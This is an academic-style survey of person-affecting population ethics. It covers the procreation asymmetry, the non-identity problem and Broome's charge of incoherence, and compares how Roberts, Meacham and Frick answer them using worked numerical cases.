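# Four defences of person-affecting population ethics: Roberts, Meacham, Frick and Bader

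## The asymmetry, the non-identity problem and the charge of incoherence

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. Couples face such choices when they consider having a child, as do governments, mostly without noticing, when they set policy on climate, health or family benefits. According to person-affecting views, one of the main families of theory in the field, morality is about how people fare. On these views, happiness matters because it matters to somebody, and a world does not become better merely by containing more of it.

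The modern discussion starts with Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*. Utilitarians judge acts by the happiness they produce, and Narveson argued that this should mean happiness produced for particular people. Where an act has no foreseeable effect on anyone, "we have no moral material to work on". In his view, people who never exist are not a group who miss out. A 1973 paper put the idea as a slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, quotes the slogan and calls the thought behind it the intuition of neutrality. He shares the intuition but argues that we must give it up. It is also well established in practice. Economists who value road safety count the gains to the people saved but leave out the well-being of their descendants, although it is predictably far larger.

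The main rival is the total view, which Greaves defines in *Population axiology* as the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. This requires well-being levels, which are numbers for how good a whole life is for the person living it, with lives above zero worth living and lives below zero not. On the total view, adding a person at +5 improves the world just as much as raising an existing person by 5. The view leads to the repugnant conclusion that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population in which every life is barely worth living would be better. Since only the sum counts, enough lives at +1 outweigh any number of lives at +100.

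### The procreation asymmetry

According to ordinary moral opinion, we have a strong moral reason not to create a person who would foreseeably have a life not worth living, but the fact that a person's life would be worth living does not by itself give us a moral reason to create her. Frick (2014) sets out this procreation asymmetry in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*. Narveson first discussed it, and Jeff McMahan named it in 1981.

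The asymmetry has several formulations, which are not equivalent. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, states it in terms of requirements, so that morality requires us not to create miserable people but does not require us to create happy ones. Someone who accepts the total view of goodness and thinks we need not always do what is best could accept this formulation, but not Frick's, on which we have no moral reason to create a happy person, not even a weak one that the parents' convenience outweighs. A third formulation is about the value of outcomes and holds that a miserable extra life makes the world worse, but a happy extra life does not make it better.

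The asymmetry is hard to explain because an explanation of one half tends to undermine the other. If never existing cannot be worse for a person, since there would be nobody for it to be worse for, then nobody loses when a couple stay childless. But Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, points out that by the same reasoning never existing cannot be better for a person either, so the miserable child is no worse off for existing. Another explanation is that harming people is generally worse than failing to benefit them. Frick notes that we often have weighty reasons to benefit people who already exist, so this general difference in strength could not explain why we would have no reason at all to create happy people. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, draws the opposite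 conclusion, that if coming into existence can be bad for someone whose life is wretched, it can be good for someone whose life is happy, and the two can differ only in how much they weigh.

### The non-identity problem

A second difficulty arises from the fact that when a child is conceived affects who that child is. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so a child conceived more than a month earlier or later would have been somebody else. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, uses this fact in the case of a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child now. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, with bad effects throughout his life, though his life is still worth living. Had she waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start.

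Most people think she should have waited. The natural reason to give, that having a child now was worse for her child, is false, because he would never have existed had she waited. A life worth living is not worse for the person who lives it than no life at all. She has therefore not harmed him, and if creating someone can benefit him, she has benefited him. Parfit grants that the claim is true if "her child" means whichever child she ends up having, but it then no longer describes anything bad for a particular person.

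This is the non-identity problem, and it is a direct objection to what Arrhenius calls the person-affecting restriction, the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one individual. The problem also arises on a large scale. If a community depletes its resources, life will be much worse some centuries later than if it had conserved them. But depletion also changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so the people who live badly then would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources, and depletion is not worse for any of them.

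In 1984 Parfit proposed a principle he called Q: if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. Q gives the expected answer in the case of the girl. It does not apply when the numbers differ, and the theories that imply Q have conflicting implications in those cases.

### Five cases

Five small choices isolate these difficulties. In each, a mother decides whether to have children and which ones to have. Her own welfare is +10 whatever she does, and nobody else's life changes.

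| Case | Options | Total well-being, mother included |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPY CHILD | No child, or a child at +5 | 10 or 15 |
| MISERABLE CHILD | No child, or a child at -5 | 10 or 5 |
| TWO POSSIBLE CHILDREN | Ann at +5, or a different child, Beth, at +10 | 15 or 20 |
| THREE OPTIONS | No child, Ann at +5, or Beth at +10 | 10, 15 or 20 |
| ONE OR TWO | One child at +10, or two other children at +6 each | 20 or 22 |

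Someone who accepts the asymmetry wants to say that the mother in HAPPY CHILD may have the child or not, and that the mother in MISERABLE CHILD should have no child. TWO POSSIBLE CHILDREN is the non-identity problem without the social detail, and the common verdict is that the mother should have Beth. THREE OPTIONS combines the asymmetry and the non-identity problem in one choice. In ONE OR TWO, both the number and the identity of the children vary, so Q does not apply. The total view favours the two children by 22 to 20, while average well-being favours the single child, at 10 against about 7.3.

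### Counting only some people

The simplest way to build a person-affecting theory is to add up well-being as the total view does, but include only some people's. Presentists count only people who exist now. Actualists count everyone who actually exists at any time, including people who exist because of the choice. Necessitarians count only those who will exist whichever option the agent takes.

All three views fail in TWO POSSIBLE CHILDREN. The mother is the only person who exists now and the only person who exists in both outcomes. Presentists and necessitarians therefore count only her +10, which is the same in both outcomes, and rank having Ann and having Beth equally. For actualists, the ranking depends on what she does. If she has Ann, then Ann counts and Beth does not, so having Ann is better by 15 to 10. If she has Beth, having Beth is better by 20 to 10. Actualism thus implies that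 she chose well whichever child she has, so it can neither guide her choice beforehand nor give grounds for criticising it afterwards.

With miserable lives the shift goes the other way. Frick imagines having to create either one person who will suffer for 25 years or another who will suffer for 50. Under actualism, whichever choice is made is wrong, and the alternative would have been right.

Presentists also cannot support the verdict on MISERABLE CHILD, since the child does not yet exist. Necessitarians can support it by counting everyone's misery but counting happiness only for people who will exist anyway. This variant, which Ben Bradley has discussed without endorsing, secures both halves of the asymmetry. But it still ranks Ann and Beth equally, because it does not count their happiness.

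### Narrow and wide views

Not everyone who holds a person-affecting view thinks the mother must have Beth. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) defines these views by their verdict that, in cases like HAPPY CHILD, we may create the happy person but need not. This definition leaves open what the mother should do in TWO POSSIBLE CHILDREN, and the paper divides the views into narrow and wide. On a narrow view, we compare outcomes only by whether the same person fares better or worse, so she may have either child. On a wide view, if she is going to have a child, it can matter that she has the better-off one.

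Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* contains a precursor of the wide view. It suggests comparing "the resulting people" with whoever the resulting people would otherwise have been, as though all the possible children were a single person. This gives the right advice when the same number of people would exist either way, but Parfit thought it something of a cheat and found that its extensions to unequal numbers led to contradictions or unwelcome advice.

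Parfit later used "wide" in a different sense. On his 2017 Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have benefited people, and being brought into existence with a good life counts as a benefit. Beth's benefit would be larger than Ann's, so the mother has a reason to prefer Beth. But the child in HAPPY CHILD would also benefit, so the principle favours creating that child, whereas wide views in the 2024 paper's sense make doing so optional.

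### The charge of incoherence

The argument usually associated with Broome is meant to show that neutrality contradicts itself even without the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman could have no child, have Ann at wellbeing level +5, or have Ann at +10, and that "neutral" means "exactly as good".

1. Adding Ann at +5 is neutral, so the world with Ann at +5 is exactly as good as the world without her.
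2. Adding Ann at +10 is also neutral, so the world with Ann at +10 is exactly as good as the world without her.
3. Things equally as good as the same thing are equally as good as each other. The two worlds with Ann are therefore equally good.
4. But Ann is better off at +10 and nobody is worse off, so the world with Ann at +10 is better.

The last two lines contradict each other. Broome concludes that at most one level of well-being can be neutral in this sense, but the intuition was that a whole range of decent lives is neutral.

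In THREE OPTIONS the children are two different people, Ann and Beth, so Beth's outcome is not better for anyone who exists in both outcomes. The final step therefore needs Q or something like it. A defender of a narrow view can reject that step, but would then have to give up the common verdict in TWO POSSIBLE CHILDREN and would still face the argument about a single child.

One could deny that betterness is transitive, as Larry Temkin has. Broome answers in *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton 1994) that "better" is the comparative of "good", and that the comparative of any property is transitive. Two other ways to avoid the charge of incoherence have attracted more support.

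The first is to say that a world with an extra happy person and the world without her are non-comparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Sartre's student, torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, may have faced two non-comparable options. Non-comparability is not transitive, so one of Ann's two worlds can be better than the other even though each is non-comparable with the childless one. Ralf Bader defends this view for populations of different sizes.

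Broome objects that neutrality of this kind is greedy. Greaves illustrates this with numbers in *Week 3*, a set of seminar notes. Suppose one person lives at 6. We could add a second person at 1, or add her and share resources so that both live at 4. Adding her at 1 leaves a world non-comparable with the original. The equal world is better than that one because it has a higher total and no inequality. If the original were better than the equal world, it would also be better than the world with the second person at 1, which contradicts their non-comparability. So the equal world is not worse than the original, even though the first person has lost 2 points and the only other change was supposedly neutral.

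Greaves remarks that a consequence need not be implausible just because it was absent from the original intuition, which seems fair for an example this small. Broome's larger example is harder to dismiss. Global warming will kill enormous numbers of people and will also change the size of the population, and greedy neutrality could cancel out the badness of the deaths. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) adds the formal objection that non-comparability arising from changes in population size conflicts with a small set of principles about betterness, including, roughly, that what is better for people is better overall.

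The other escape is to let verdicts depend on which options are available. This means rejecting the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that how two options compare does not depend on what other options there are. Melinda Roberts, Christopher Meacham and Frick all do so in some form. Broome's half of the 1994 exchange shows why the idea is attractive. If the only alternative is no child, the mother may have Ann at +5. If she could also have Ann at +10, having her at +5 is wrong, though she may still have no child. Most people who share the intuition of neutrality would accept these verdicts, and the mother could use them as advice.

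Broome doubts that a person-affecting theory remains usable. Suppose a family could have one child with wellbeing 5, two children with 6 and 1, or two with 4 each, and we compare each pair of options by the total wellbeing of the people who exist in both. The unequal pair then beats the only child, because the elder child has 6 instead of 5. The only child beats the equal pair, because 5 exceeds 4. But the equal pair beats the unequal one, by 8 to 7, so every option loses to another. Greaves notes in defence of such theories that they can avoid this circle by giving a single ranking for each set of options, since the circle comes from pooling comparisons made in separate choices, but their defenders then have to specify that ranking.

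*A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* raises a related worry with three options: Amy alone at 1, Bobby alone at 100, or both at 10. On a narrow view, creating Amy alone is permissible when the only alternative is creating Bobby alone. When the third option is added, it seems wrong to create Amy at 1 when both could live at 10, and wrong to create both at 10 when Bobby could live at 100. Only creating Bobby alone is then permissible, so adding an option that nobody should choose has made a previously permissible choice wrong.

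## Counting only the losses of people who exist: Roberts and Meacham

Presentists, actualists and necessitarians all leave some people out of the count. Melinda Roberts counts everyone, including people who never exist, but ignores some of their losses. By her definition, a person suffers a loss when agents could have given that person more well-being than they did. She accepts comparativism, the claim that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, so a child who would have been happy but is never conceived also suffers a loss. Roberts called her rule variabilism and states it in *Scholarship*, a list of her works with summaries. The rule gives a loss full moral significance in an outcome where the person who suffers it exists at some time, and none in an outcome where that person never exists.

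Both halves of the asymmetry follow. If the mother in HAPPY CHILD has no child, the child loses 5, but this loss has no weight because the child never exists in that outcome. If the mother has the child, nobody loses anything. Nothing counts against either option, so she may choose either. In MISERABLE CHILD, the child is at -5 if she is born, and Roberts puts her at 0 if she is not, so being born makes her 5 worse off. She exists in the outcome where she suffers this loss, so it counts in full and the mother should not have her. Gains count only when they prevent a loss that counts, which is why sparing the miserable child her life counts but giving the happy child a life does not.

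Frick finds this treatment of gains ad hoc. He asks why it does not always matter that existing people gain, if avoiding losses for them always matters. In the blog post *Non-identity, Variability and Actualist Partiality*, Chappell (2013) likewise sees no theoretical rationale for the rule. Roberts replied under the post that variabilism "isn't an argument for the Asymmetry". It answers the many critics who hold that nobody can accept both halves of the asymmetry without contradiction, by showing how to do so. Roberts also denied that the rule is arbitrary, on the grounds that only one of the two losses belongs to "a flesh and blood creature who suffers".

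The point about consistency seems right. The point about flesh and blood is weaker, because it explains why we might ignore a loss that nobody exists to suffer, but not why a living person's happiness should count for nothing when her misery would have counted in full.

Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, goes further and argues against the asymmetry itself. In Chappell's example, a colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant, unreachable place unless you eat a particular apple. Chappell thinks you have good reason not to eat it, but under variabilism the colony's happiness gives you no such reason. Chappell also thinks parents may decline to have happy children only because pregnancy and child-rearing are too much to demand. Chappell prefers the view that benefits to people who need never exist count for less than benefits to people who exist anyway.

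Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, a conference draft, criticises views that give losses from never existing some smaller weight. If these losses had any weight, creating enough happy children should make up for letting one existing child fall from 10 to 0. She doubts that twenty would be enough, and complains that defenders of such views tend not to give a number. This is a good reason not to sacrifice existing children for new ones. But it doesn't defeat Chappell's apple case, in which an existing person loses almost nothing.

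The 2025 draft also revises variabilism, which becomes the "loss distinction thesis" and is now only a necessary condition. A loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. Other principles must settle the rest. This fits her 2024 book, *The Existence Puzzles*, which defends nine moral principles but no complete theory, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The draft also restricts neutrality, so that an extra happy person leaves the world no worse provided that no available outcome is better for that person. If the woman in Broome's argument could have Ann at +10, having Ann at +5 is worse than having no child.

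In her book draft *Modal Ethics*, Roberts (2017) denies that this makes her rankings inconsistent. She holds that what agents can do is part of what a world is like, so a world where Ann lives at +5 and her mother could have done better for her differs from one where Ann lives at +5 and her mother could not have.

### Children who could have fared better

Roberts's answer to the non-identity problem depends on whether the same child could have had a better life. Roberts (2016), in *Modal Ethics Part I*, works through a case of Gregory Kavka's. Luc takes a pleasure pill before conceiving a child, and the pill impairs the child, Andy, whose wellbeing is +8. Had Luc taken an aspirin instead, he would have conceived at a slightly different time and had another child, Ruth, at +10, so the pill seems not to have been worse for Andy.

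Roberts points to a third possibility, in which Luc takes the aspirin and conceives Andy anyway, unimpaired and at +10. This is extremely unlikely, but no law of nature rules it out, just as someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can still open it by luck. Andy therefore suffers a loss in an outcome where he exists. The improbability does not excuse Luc, because before he chose, Andy's conception was just as unlikely with the pill as with the aspirin. The aspirin therefore offered Andy the same tiny chance of existing, and a better life if he did. Roberts says the same about Parfit's depletion case and about climate change.

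Because Andy suffers a loss, Luc's act can be wrong, but Roberts needs a further principle to show that it is. It is also hard to see how her argument applies to Parfit's 14-year-old girl, since the girl's child would have had no chance of existing if she had waited several years. Roberts would have to identify something better the girl could have done for the same child.

Sometimes no such possibility exists, as when a child has a genetic condition that nobody can cure but her life is still clearly worth living. Roberts concludes that having the child is then permissible, provided nobody else could have fared better either. She imagines that Kavka's pill is also a fertility drug, without which Luc could not conceive any child, and thinks it is at least unclear whether he does wrong. In the 2025 draft, she still describes the loss that counts as that of a child "brought into an avoidably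 burdened existence", so she seems to draw the line in the same place.

It follows that the mother in TWO POSSIBLE CHILDREN may have Ann, since Ann could not have lived at more than +5. In THREE OPTIONS she may choose any of the three options, and in ONE OR TWO she may have the single child or the pair. Frick thinks we should not accept the first of these verdicts for the sake of the asymmetry. Roberts answers that our confidence that the verdict is wrong comes from an option the description omits. In her 2017 draft, she discusses a choice just like THREE OPTIONS and argues that having the worse-off child is clearly wrong only where that child could have fared better. Anyone who accepts that Ann's life could not have been better but still thinks the mother should have Beth needs a different theory.

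### Meacham: adding up the harm

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, tries to supply one. He starts from what he calls the harm-minimizing view and describes it as a quantitative version of the view Roberts published in 1998. A person's peak is the highest well-being level she has in any available outcome, counting 0 for outcomes where she does not exist. The harm in an outcome is then a sum over the people who exist in it:

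harm = sum of (each person's peak − that person's well-being in the outcome)

An agent may choose an option exactly when no other option does less harm. Suppose two people could both live at +10, or the first could live at +15 and the second at 0. The equal outcome does 5 units of harm, because the first person could have had +15, and the unequal outcome does 10, because the second could have had +10. The agent must choose the equal outcome, but only because it does less harm.

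In HAPPY CHILD, neither option does any harm. In MISERABLE CHILD, having the child does 5 units of harm and having no child does none. So far Meacham agrees with Roberts. He would also agree with her about Ann and Beth if he treated them as two people, since each would then be as well off as she could be.

He avoids this by changing who counts as the same person when we calculate peaks. He borrows from David Lewis's counterpart theory, on which "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if someone relevantly similar to Bob, a counterpart, is a plumber in some possible world. For Lewis, which similarities are relevant depends on the context. Meacham does not want the wrongness of the girl's choice to vary with the conversation, so he fixes the pairing for moral purposes. To assess one outcome against another, we pair people under four conditions:

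1. Each person has at most one counterpart in the other outcome, and no two people share one.
2. Anyone who exists before the choice has a counterpart with exactly the same history up to that time.
3. We pair as many people as possible. Meacham calls the relation "saturating" for this reason.
4. Among the pairings that remain, we use one that gives the outcome under assessment the least harm.

In TWO POSSIBLE CHILDREN the mother's counterpart is herself. That leaves only Ann in one outcome and only Beth in the other, so the third condition makes them counterparts. Ann's peak becomes +10, so having Ann does 5 units of harm, and the mother must have Beth. Meacham adds that this restores the natural objection to the 14-year-old girl's decision, that it was worse for her child.

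In THREE OPTIONS the harms are 0 for having no child, 5 for having Ann and 0 for having Beth. The mother may therefore have Beth or no child, which is what most people who accept the asymmetry want to say. The result in ONE OR TWO is less attractive. If the mother has two children at +6, one is the counterpart of the single child at +10 and falls 4 short of that level. The other has no counterpart, so +6 is the best she can have. Having two children therefore does 4 units of harm and having one does none, so the mother must have only one. This would be true even if the two children could each live at +9.9, because the extra child's happiness cannot make up for even the smallest shortfall in her sibling's.

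The same feature lets Meacham avoid the repugnant conclusion. If we could create either ten people at +100 or a larger population at +1, ten members of the larger population would each be 99 units worse off than they could have been. The total harm would be 990 units, however many more people we added at +1.

### The mere addition paradox

Parfit's mere addition paradox arises from three judgments that are each plausible but seem impossible to combine. Meacham uses three populations. SMALL has ten people at +10, MIXED has ten at +10 and ten more at +5, and EQUAL has twenty at +9. MIXED seems no worse than SMALL, since it only adds ten happy people. EQUAL seems better than MIXED, since its people are better off on average and equally well off. But SMALL seems at least as good as EQUAL, since denying this is a first step towards the repugnant conclusion.

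| Options open | Harm in SMALL | Harm in MIXED | Harm in EQUAL | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMALL, MIXED | 0 | 0 | – | Both |
| MIXED, EQUAL | – | 40 | 10 | EQUAL |
| SMALL, EQUAL | 0 | – | 10 | SMALL |
| All three | 0 | 40 | 10 | SMALL |

The 40 units come from ten people at +5 whose counterparts in EQUAL live at +9, and the 10 units come from ten people at +9 whose counterparts live at +10.

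The first and last rows together violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. When SMALL and MIXED are the only options, the agent may choose either. When EQUAL is also available, MIXED becomes wrong and SMALL does not, although the agent should not choose EQUAL. If independence held, the verdicts in the first three rows would leave nothing permissible in the last. EQUAL would rule out MIXED, SMALL would also be ruled out because it is on a par with MIXED, and SMALL would rule out EQUAL. Meacham proves that no theory can respect the three judgments, always leave a permissible option and satisfy independence, so he counts the violation as a strength. He also considers Roberts's way of avoiding the violation, which is to treat a world with different alternatives as a different world. He notes that no outcome could then appear in two different choices, which would make independence empty.

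He calls a harder test case Asymmetric Creation. An agent can create nobody, two people at +5 and +10, or two people at +6 and +9. The fourth condition matches the person at +5 with the one at +6, and the person at +10 with the one at +9. In either pair the agent creates, one person is 1 unit worse off than their match, so creating that pair does 1 unit of harm. Creating nobody does no harm, so it is the only permissible option.

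Meacham admits that this looks odd. He thinks it does because we notice that either pair would be permissible if the only alternative were creating nobody, and then apply independence without realising it. He compares a choice between nobody, a pair at +5 and +10, and a pair at +10 and +20, where it does seem wrong to create the worse-off pair even though it would be permissible if the only alternative were nobody. But in that case the agent can create two people without shortchanging either. In Asymmetric Creation she cannot, and the comparison gives no reason to think that she should therefore create nobody. The problem also arises in more ordinary cases. A couple who could raise two children at +7 each, or at +5 and +9, would do 2 units of harm either way. If those were their only ways of having children, they would have to remain childless, unless childlessness harmed them at least as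 much.

### Extinction and the choice of counterparts

Both theories face the objection that, in a future with many happy people and a few miserable ones, the miserable lives count against it and nothing counts in its favour. Jeff McMahan imagines populating a distant planet where it is statistically certain that many people will have good lives and far fewer will have bad ones. The asymmetry seems to require us to leave the planet empty.

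Roberts replies that each possible person faces a gamble with a high chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one, and that we may take such a gamble for an existing child who would otherwise live at 0. Populating the planet is therefore permissible, though not required. She also thinks that, other things equal, human extinction makes the world neither better nor worse. She still ranks the populated world, with its miserable minority, below the empty one. Her 2017 draft treated the evaluation of acts and the ranking of outcomes as very closely connected, but she now says the connection often fails when probabilities are involved. Her reply works only if nobody can tell in advance who will be miserable, because otherwise those people would have no favourable gamble.

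A numerical example illustrates the objection to Meacham. Suppose ending humanity would deprive each of 8 billion living people of 20 units of well-being, 160 billion in total. Survival would lead to 10 trillion future people, of whom 20 billion would live at -10. Survival would then do 200 billion units of harm, more than extinction would, so Meacham's view makes extinction obligatory however well everyone else would live.

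Meacham gives several answers to an earlier version of the objection, from Richard Sikora and Nils Holtug. First, our reactions to extinction also reflect other concerns, such as a right to procreate and the value of the species. Second, any choice has distant effects that leave some people worse off, so a couple has no reason to expect more harm from having a child than from not having one. Third, if we measure harm by expected well-being, a small risk of misery need not make procreation wrong. The second answer works for a couple's decision, but not for a decision to end all reproduction, because there would then be no later people to harm. The third is stronger and shares the limits of Roberts's reply. When Meacham simplifies the case to a deity who could add one extremely happy person and one whose life is barely not worth living, he accepts that the deity should add neither, and reports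 that this no longer strikes him as wrong.

One could object that Meacham designed the pairing to produce the right answers. Ann and Beth may have nothing in common except that each is the only new person in her outcome, and the fourth condition refers to the harm that the pairing is supposed to help us measure. Meacham says he includes this condition mainly so that the verdicts do not depend on which of several eligible pairings we pick. He also argues that we have to judge a moral theory and a way of identifying people together, partly by whether their verdicts are plausible. Finally, he suggests that we naturally compare people across outcomes wherever we can, which would explain why the girl's choice seems worse for "her child".

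These replies make the pairing less arbitrary, but Ann and Beth are still different people. Meacham allows that someone who rejects counterpart theory could keep the calculation without the interpretation, but concedes that the calculation would then be less well motivated. On that calculation, the mother who has Ann would still have done 5 units of harm, even though Ann could never have lived at +10 and has lost nothing.

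## Reasons that depend on a person's existence: Frick

Meacham reaches the common verdict on Ann and Beth by treating them as one person. Frick treats them as two people and instead gives a different account of the kind of reason well-being provides. Presentists, actualists and necessitarians disagree with total utilitarians about whose well-being counts, but in Frick's view they all treat well-being as something to promote. If it is, making an existing person happier and creating a new happy person are two ways of doing the same thing. Anyone who wants to deny that we have a reason to create the new person must then exclude some people's well-being, and excluding the happy child's in HAPPY CHILD means excluding Beth's as well.

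Frick argues that promotion is the wrong model for most values. We have reason to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create more people so that they could treat one another justly too. He thinks the same is true of freedom, equality and honesty. Promotion also makes people replaceable, since they matter only as containers for well-being. Frick holds instead that well-being matters because people matter. Reasons to benefit a person are then what he calls bearer-dependent, meaning that we have them only if the person exists.

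### Why a missing happy person is no cause for concern

His argument against a reason to create happy people runs as follows.

1. It matters that people have well-being only if, and because, people themselves matter.
2. A person matters only if, and because, she has moral status, which rests on properties of hers, such as the capacity to choose ends.
3. A person has properties in an outcome only if she exists in that outcome.
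4. So the fact that someone is not happy in an outcome is a matter of moral concern only if she exists there.
5. If we had a moral reason to create someone because she would be happy, failing to do so would be a matter of moral concern.
6. So we have no such reason.

So if the child in HAPPY CHILD is never born, it is true that the child is not happy, but there is no child whose unhappiness we could regret.

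Frick's argument depends most on its fifth step. A critic can accept that nothing in the childless outcome is regrettable and still think that the other outcome has something in its favour. If the mother has the child, the child exists, has moral status and enjoys a good life, so by Frick's first two premises the child's happiness matters in that outcome. Frick needs to explain why this gives the mother no reason to have the child, when the misery of the child in MISERABLE CHILD, who also exists only if the mother creates her, does give a reason against creating her.

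### Promises and standards

Frick's explanation draws on promises. Suppose I could promise to walk your dog tomorrow. If I know I won't be able to, I have a reason not to promise. But the fact that I could keep the promise is no reason to make it. My reason to walk the dog depends on your having a claim to it, and you have no such claim unless I promise.

Frick generalises this with the idea of a normative standard, a test that applies only to outcomes in which its ground exists. The ground of a promissory standard is the claim of the person who received the promise, and that of a child's well-being is the child. We have reason to avoid outcomes that fail a standard, but no reason to prefer an outcome that passes it to one where it does not apply. Similarly, a climber without a working oxygen mask has a prudential reason to stay off Everest, but owning a mask is not a reason to climb it.

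For procreation, the standard becomes the Threshold Requirement: I have a moral reason to (if I create a person, make that person's life at least worth living). The brackets show that the reason covers the whole conditional. If the requirement were instead "If I create a person, I have a reason to make her life worth living," the reason would arise only once I created her, so a couple who knew that their child would be miserable would have no reason beforehand not to conceive. It could also be a reason to do the impossible, since nobody can make the life of a child with Tay-Sachs disease worth living. Frick regards the first problem as decisive and the second as debatable.

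When the reason governs the whole conditional, it is a reason to avoid creating someone whose life is not worth living. One can do this either by giving the person a good life or by not creating her.

We still need to get from a reason about a conditional to a reason about having a child, and logicians usually forbid this kind of step. It is necessarily true that if there is water in the glass, there is something in the glass. There may in fact be water in it, but it does not follow that the glass necessarily has something in it. Frick therefore adopts two restricted rules, following Patricia Greenspan:

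- Rule 1: if I have reason to (if p, then q), and I can no longer prevent p, then I have reason to do q.
- Rule 2: if I have reason to (if p, then q), and I cannot bring about q, then I have reason not to do p.

Let p be "I create this child" and q be "her life is worth living". In MISERABLE CHILD, the mother cannot raise the child's welfare above -5, so by Rule 2 she has a reason not to have the child. In HAPPY CHILD, the mother can make q true, but neither rule implies that she has a reason to have the child. If she does have the child, Rule 1 gives her a reason to make the child's life worth living. The restriction in Rule 1 also avoids the unwelcome conclusion that, since we should take the means to our ends, a murderer has a reason to buy poison. As long as he can still buy the poison, he can also give up his plan.

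In *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, Aaron (2022) points out that Frick's rules apply only when a bad result is unalterable, whereas it should be enough that the result is foreseeable. Parents who could give a child a decent life, but predictably will not, also have a reason not to conceive, and Frick would need a further rule to cover them.

### Choosing Beth over Ann

The Threshold Requirement does not favour Beth, because Ann's life at +5 is also worth living. Frick adds that an outcome can satisfy a standard to a greater or lesser degree. A climber with two working masks should take the better one if she climbs, though neither mask is a reason to climb. Similarly, a mother who could have one particular child at +5 or at +10 has a reason to choose +10 if she has that child. This is a contrastive reason, a reason to do one thing rather than another but not necessarily rather than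 nothing.

The Selection Requirement extends this to different children. The mother has a contrastive reason to create Beth rather than Ann if she is going to create someone, but she has no reason to create Beth rather than nobody. Benefits to existing people are different. If I can give either a small benefit to one person or a large one to another, I should give the large one, but I would also have a reason to give the small one if the alternative were to give nothing.

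Frick says that the Selection Requirement is not a narrow person-affecting principle. Having Ann is neither bad nor worse for anybody, and he thinks a mother who gave Ann the best life Ann could have would not have wronged her. In his abstract for *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) describes the theory as a middle way between narrow theories and total or wide ones.

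Frick nevertheless tries to derive the requirement from bearer-dependent reasons. Once someone exists, we have reason to hope that her life goes as well as any life could, not just as well as hers could have gone. If Ann's life is mediocre because of an incurable condition, we can regret this for her sake. If the mother has Beth instead, she brings the world closer to how she would ideally want it to be.

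This argument would also give the mother a reason to stay childless in HAPPY CHILD. Suppose that the ideal life is at +20. Ann falls 15 short of it and Beth falls 10 short, which favours Beth. But a childless world contains no child who falls short, so it would be closer to the ideal than either. Frick blocks this by applying the comparison only among outcomes in which the mother creates someone. He can say that a childless outcome does not belong in the comparison because it has no child for whose sake we could want anything. But in MISERABLE CHILD he does compare having a child with having none. His theory of reasons allows the restriction but does not imply it. The restriction comes from a separate principle, that when two standards of the same kind would apply in different outcomes, we should choose the outcome that satisfies its standard better. The Selection Requirement is therefore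 an addition to that theory, and we have to judge it by how well the principle does in other cases.

### Three options, and one child or two

Frick also starts from reasons when explaining which outcomes are better. On what he calls the biconditional buck-passing view, one available outcome is better than another if and only if, and because, a fully informed agent would have reason, all things considered, to bring about the first rather than the second. He rejects Michael Tooley's position that a happy child makes the world better but nobody has any reason to create her, because he cannot see what "better" would then mean.

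In THREE OPTIONS, the mother has a reason to have Beth rather than Ann, so the outcome with Beth is better than the outcome with Ann. She has no reason to prefer having either child to having no child, or the reverse, and raising Beth's welfare from +10 to +20 would not change this. Frick concludes that having no child is on a par with both, a relation that, like non-comparability, is not transitive. This answers the argument usually associated with Broome, because two outcomes can each be on a par with a third without being equally good.

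The mother may therefore have Beth or no child, as on Meacham's view. If she has Ann, she can be criticised because she could have had Beth, but Frick thinks it too strong to say that she has made the world worse than it would have been with no child. Frick does not need the comparison of two outcomes to depend on a third in this case, but he does need it to in the mere addition paradox, where his ranking matches Meacham's verdicts.

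Frick defends it with an example from Frances Kamm. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you throw Peter, a bystander, in front of it, which would paralyse him. Many people think you should not throw him. Now suppose you could also save the five by diverting the trolley towards Peter, which would kill him. Many people think this is permissible. Throwing him then seems the better choice, since you would otherwise have killed him. If which outcome is better depends on what we have reason to choose, the new option has changed which of the two original outcomes is better.

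The theory gives much less guidance in ONE OR TWO. The Selection Requirement compares one new person with one other, so it does not apply to a choice between one child at +10 and two at +6, where all else is not equal. If we extended it by comparing the single child with either of the two, it would favour the single child, which is Meacham's result. If we do not extend it, the mother has no reason to prefer either outcome, and the two are on a par. Frick does not say whether he would extend it, but he rejects the general claim that populations of different sizes are only imprecisely comparable, partly because of what it implies about adding miserable lives.

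### Does the structure explain the asymmetry?

Most of Frick's critics think that he has described the asymmetry in new terms without explaining it. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) argue in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* that his account is more plausible than earlier ones but depends on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect restates the original. They also deny that putting the reason outside the conditional helps.

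Aaron derives the difficulty from the logic of conditionals by supposing that you have a reason to make "if you create someone, she will not be happy" false. This conditional is false only if you create someone and she is happy, so you can act on the reason only by creating someone and making her happy. If we have this reason as well as Frick's, procreation is symmetrical again, and nothing about conditional reasons as such justifies accepting only his.

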